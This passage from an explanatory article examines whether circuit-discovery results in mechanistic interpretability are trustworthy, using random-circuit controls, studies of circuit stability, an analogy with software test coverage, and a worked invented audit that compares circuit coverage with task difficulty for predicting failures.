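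The auditor in the invented audit could draw random circuits for all 500 behaviours, using the same sizes and number of attempts as the real search. If random circuits reached the pass mark for 10 behaviours, the 72% would hardly change. If they reached it for 300, and the real search passed on all of those too, the search would have explained only 60 of the remaining 200 behaviours, or 30%. Yavuz's control, which took activations from other questions of the same kind, is stricter because it can expose components that matter for every question.

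### Predicting the effect of an intervention

A figure can beat every control and still be useless for prediction. Wu and Barez tested whether their score predicted the result of a different experiment. They gave prompts such as "The doctor said that" to GPT-2 small and kept those where the model strongly preferred the pronoun that fits the gender stereotype. For each of 32 prompts, they took the best and the worst of ten circuits, found gender-related features in each, and set those features to zero.

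The model's preference, measured as the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she", averaged 0.542 before any features were removed. Removing the features found in the best circuits lowered it by 0.063, compared with 0.011 for the worst circuits. The best circuits also lowered it more per feature removed, so their larger effect wasn't just due to containing more features.

This is good evidence that the score measures something real, since the researchers didn't use the change in bias to calculate it. But the prediction is modest, because they kept only prompts whose best circuit scored above 0.8 and tested each circuit on the prompt it was meant to explain. Even the best circuits left nearly nine-tenths of the bias in place.

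### Do stable circuits go with better performance?

Sun (2025) claims in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that circuits can help predict how well a model generalises. If a model uses one method for a whole task, its circuit should stay much the same when the task varies. A model that uses a different method for each variation will eventually encounter a variation it has no method for.

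Sun doesn't divide edges into those inside and outside the circuit. Each edge gets a number, the average change in the model's performance when that edge is ablated. To compare two versions of a task, Sun ranks the edges by this number for each version and calculates Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical. For n edges without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

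Suppose five edges rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one version of a task and 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 on another. The squared differences are 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Stability is the average correlation over pairs of versions. If a task can be divided into versions in several ways, Sun uses the division with the lowest average.

The first case study is addition in Gemma-2-2b. Each number had between one and eight digits, which gives 64 versions of the task. When Sun grouped versions with a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed about five families. For example, problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number. The model was also more accurate when the longer number came first. Swapping the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%, though someone who understood addition would know that the order doesn't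 matter.

The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one family, and near 1 there are almost 64. Most of the families appear between 0.58 and 0.79. Sun also plotted the circuits without a threshold, and the same groups were visible, so the grouping is more trustworthy than the count of five.

The second case study, on logical expressions in the model phi-1.5, suggests that a stable circuit isn't always better. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" doesn't change the answer, so the model should use the same circuit with and without them. It used different circuits, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added brackets. In expressions that also contain "and" or "or", brackets can change the answer. For example, "not (True and False)" is true, but "not True and False" is false. The model used different circuits here too, but its accuracy held steady.

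Sun concludes that whether stability is desirable depends on what we know about the task. That is reasonable, but it makes the measure less useful as a warning sign. An auditor who saw only that the circuits differed would have expected trouble with all three types of expression, but there was trouble with only one.

In the third case study, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b judged whether sports statements such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" were plausible (Cazorla is a soccer player). Asking the models to reason step by step raised both their accuracy and their stability. But Sun divided the statements at random, so the five groups weren't really different versions of the task. The reasoning prompts could also have made the circuits more alike for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and two models are too few to tell.

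In the case studies, differences between circuits often matched differences in performance, which is evidence that they aren't only artefacts. But the studies don't show that an auditor could have predicted performance from the circuits. In the addition study, Sun measured circuits and accuracy on the same 64 versions, and the number of digits might have predicted accuracy just as well. A stronger test would use circuits for the 36 versions with up to six digits to predict accuracy on the other 28, then compare those predictions with ones based only on the number of digits.

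### Coverage in software testing

Software engineers have long used a similar percentage called code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that run at least once during testing. It is useful for finding untested code, but a test can run an instruction without checking that it always works. For example, a single test of a function that divides a total by the number of items might use a total of 10 and 2 items. That test runs the whole function, so coverage is 100%, but the function still fails when there are 0 items.

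It is also easy to overestimate how well code coverage predicts the number of faults that tests find, unless one compares test sets of the same size. Suppose that sets of 10 tests cover 40–60% of a program and find 5 of its 20 known faults on average, and that sets of 100 tests cover 80–90% and find 14. If, among sets of the same size, those with higher coverage find no more faults, then the number of tests explains the whole increase from 5 to 14.

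Researchers who test neural networks use a version of this measure called neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. It can easily fail the test against controls. If each neuron in an untrained network has an independent 50% chance of activating on each input, the chance that a given neuron has never activated after ten inputs is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, so the untrained network's neuron coverage is about 99.9%.

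The comparison with circuits isn't exact, because code coverage and neuron coverage measure which parts a test used, while the auditor's coverage measures which behaviours have a circuit that passed. But circuit research has a close parallel to the problem with test set size, because some behaviours are easier than others, and a model might both perform better on them and have circuits for them that are easier to find.

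### A study that could separate the positions

To find out whether coverage carries useful information, researchers could run a study like this:

1. Before looking at any results, fix the counting rule, the pass mark and the definition of a failure.
2. Rate the difficulty of each behaviour without using circuits, for example by the model's error rate on a separate set of prompts.
3. Use half of the behaviours to work out how often the model fails, depending on coverage and difficulty.
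4. For the other half, search for circuits and write down a forecast for each behaviour before testing the model on new prompts.
5. Compare these forecasts with ones based on difficulty alone.
6. Repeat the comparison with a second counting rule, and with random circuits in place of the ones the search found.

Suppose the company in the invented audit tests all 500 behaviours on new prompts, and counts a behaviour as a failure if at least a tenth of the model's answers are unacceptable. The model fails on 18 of the 360 explained behaviours and 17 of the 140 unexplained ones, or 5% against 12%. Coverage seems to identify where the model is reliable. Then the company separates easy behaviours from hard ones:

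| | Explained | Not explained |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 320 fail (2.5%) | 2 of 80 fail (2.5%) |
| Hard | 10 of 40 fail (25%) | 15 of 60 fail (25%) |
| All | 18 of 360 fail (5%) | 17 of 140 fail (12%) |

Among behaviours of the same difficulty, those explained by a circuit fail as often as the unexplained ones. The explained behaviours fail less often overall only because 89% of them are easy, compared with 57% of the unexplained ones.

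If a forecaster gives a 5% chance of failure, the squared error is 0.95² when the behaviour fails and 0.05² when it doesn't. The Brier score is the average of these errors across forecasts, so lower is better.

| What the forecaster knows | Forecast chance of failure | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall failure rate | 7% | 0.0651 |
| Whether the behaviour has a circuit | 5% or 12% | 0.0641 |
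| Whether the behaviour is hard | 2.5% or 25% | 0.0570 |
| Both | 2.5% or 25% | 0.0570 |

Knowing about circuits helps slightly if the forecaster knows nothing else, and not at all if they know the difficulty. For simplicity, these scores use the same 500 behaviours that supplied the failure rates. The real study would compute them on the half of the behaviours held back for testing.

The study is too small for the company to conclude that coverage is useless in general. With 40 explained and 60 unexplained hard behaviours, the margin of error on the difference between the two failure rates is about 17 percentage points, so the study could have missed a fairly large benefit. It would need about 250 hard behaviours in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 25% to 15%.

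Adjusting for difficulty may hide something real about the model. Some behaviours may be easy because the model has a clear mechanism for them, which would also make their circuits easier to find. Coverage would then reflect something about the model and wouldn't be just an artefact. Even so, the figure would be of little use to the company, which could have measured difficulty directly with far less work.

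Suppose the model failed on 4 of the 40 explained hard behaviours (10%) and 21 of the 60 unexplained ones (35%). If that gap also appeared among the behaviours held back for testing and remained under a different counting rule, it would support the claim that coverage carries information. If it appeared with circuits made of attention heads but not with circuits made of neurons, coverage would be informative only under particular protocols. The artefact argument would be strongest if random circuits predicted failures as well as the real ones.

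### What auditors should record

There is no agreed standard for checking studies of this kind. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, call for researchers to develop one together, and offer examples of what it might include. For patching experiments, they suggest that an auditor should:

- define the behaviour and the hypotheses;
- collect the model version, code, prompts, random seeds and metrics;
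- check that the prompts are relevant and don't leak answers;
- confirm that corrupted prompts are realistic and change the model's behaviour;
- check that the metric and the choice of components fit the claim;
- record the clean and corrupted results before patching;
- reproduce some of the results;
- repeat the analysis with other metrics, corruptions, seeds and prompts;
- look for components that back each other up or work against the behaviour, and write down the limitations.

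The paper also recommends that researchers run their method on random models or scrambled labels and confirm that the results get worse.

They illustrate the point about metrics with an imagined hospital model that decides whether a patient's symptoms are urgent. A study reports that patching certain components raises the probability of "urgent". An auditor finds that many of these components barely change the model's preference for "urgent" over "non-urgent", which can happen if patching suppresses a third answer. Suppose "urgent" and "non-urgent" each have a logit of 1 and a third answer has a logit of 3. The probability of "urgent" is about 11%. If patching lowers the third logit to 1, that probability rises to about 33%, even though the model is no better at telling urgent cases from the rest.

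Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that authors should say whether they are making a causal claim, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. One assumption in the invented audit is that patching doesn't activate pathways that are normally dormant. A high faithfulness score doesn't test this assumption, because a dormant pathway activated by patching could produce the high score.

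Lin and Liu found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of ten well-known papers they had hand-picked. They report the same result for another 30 papers, but that evidence is weaker because the assessors read only the abstracts and basic details, where they were unlikely to find such a section.

Even a simple checklist can catch serious errors. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated evaluator that compares a study's claims with its results. In one example on the John and Mary task, the documentation claimed that the circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the baseline.

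Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they want their proposed system tested in practice before anyone relies on it. Their list would improve the invented audit, but the auditor could follow every item and still not know whether coverage predicts failures. To find out, the auditor would also have to record each forecast, its date, and how well difficulty alone would have predicted the failures.
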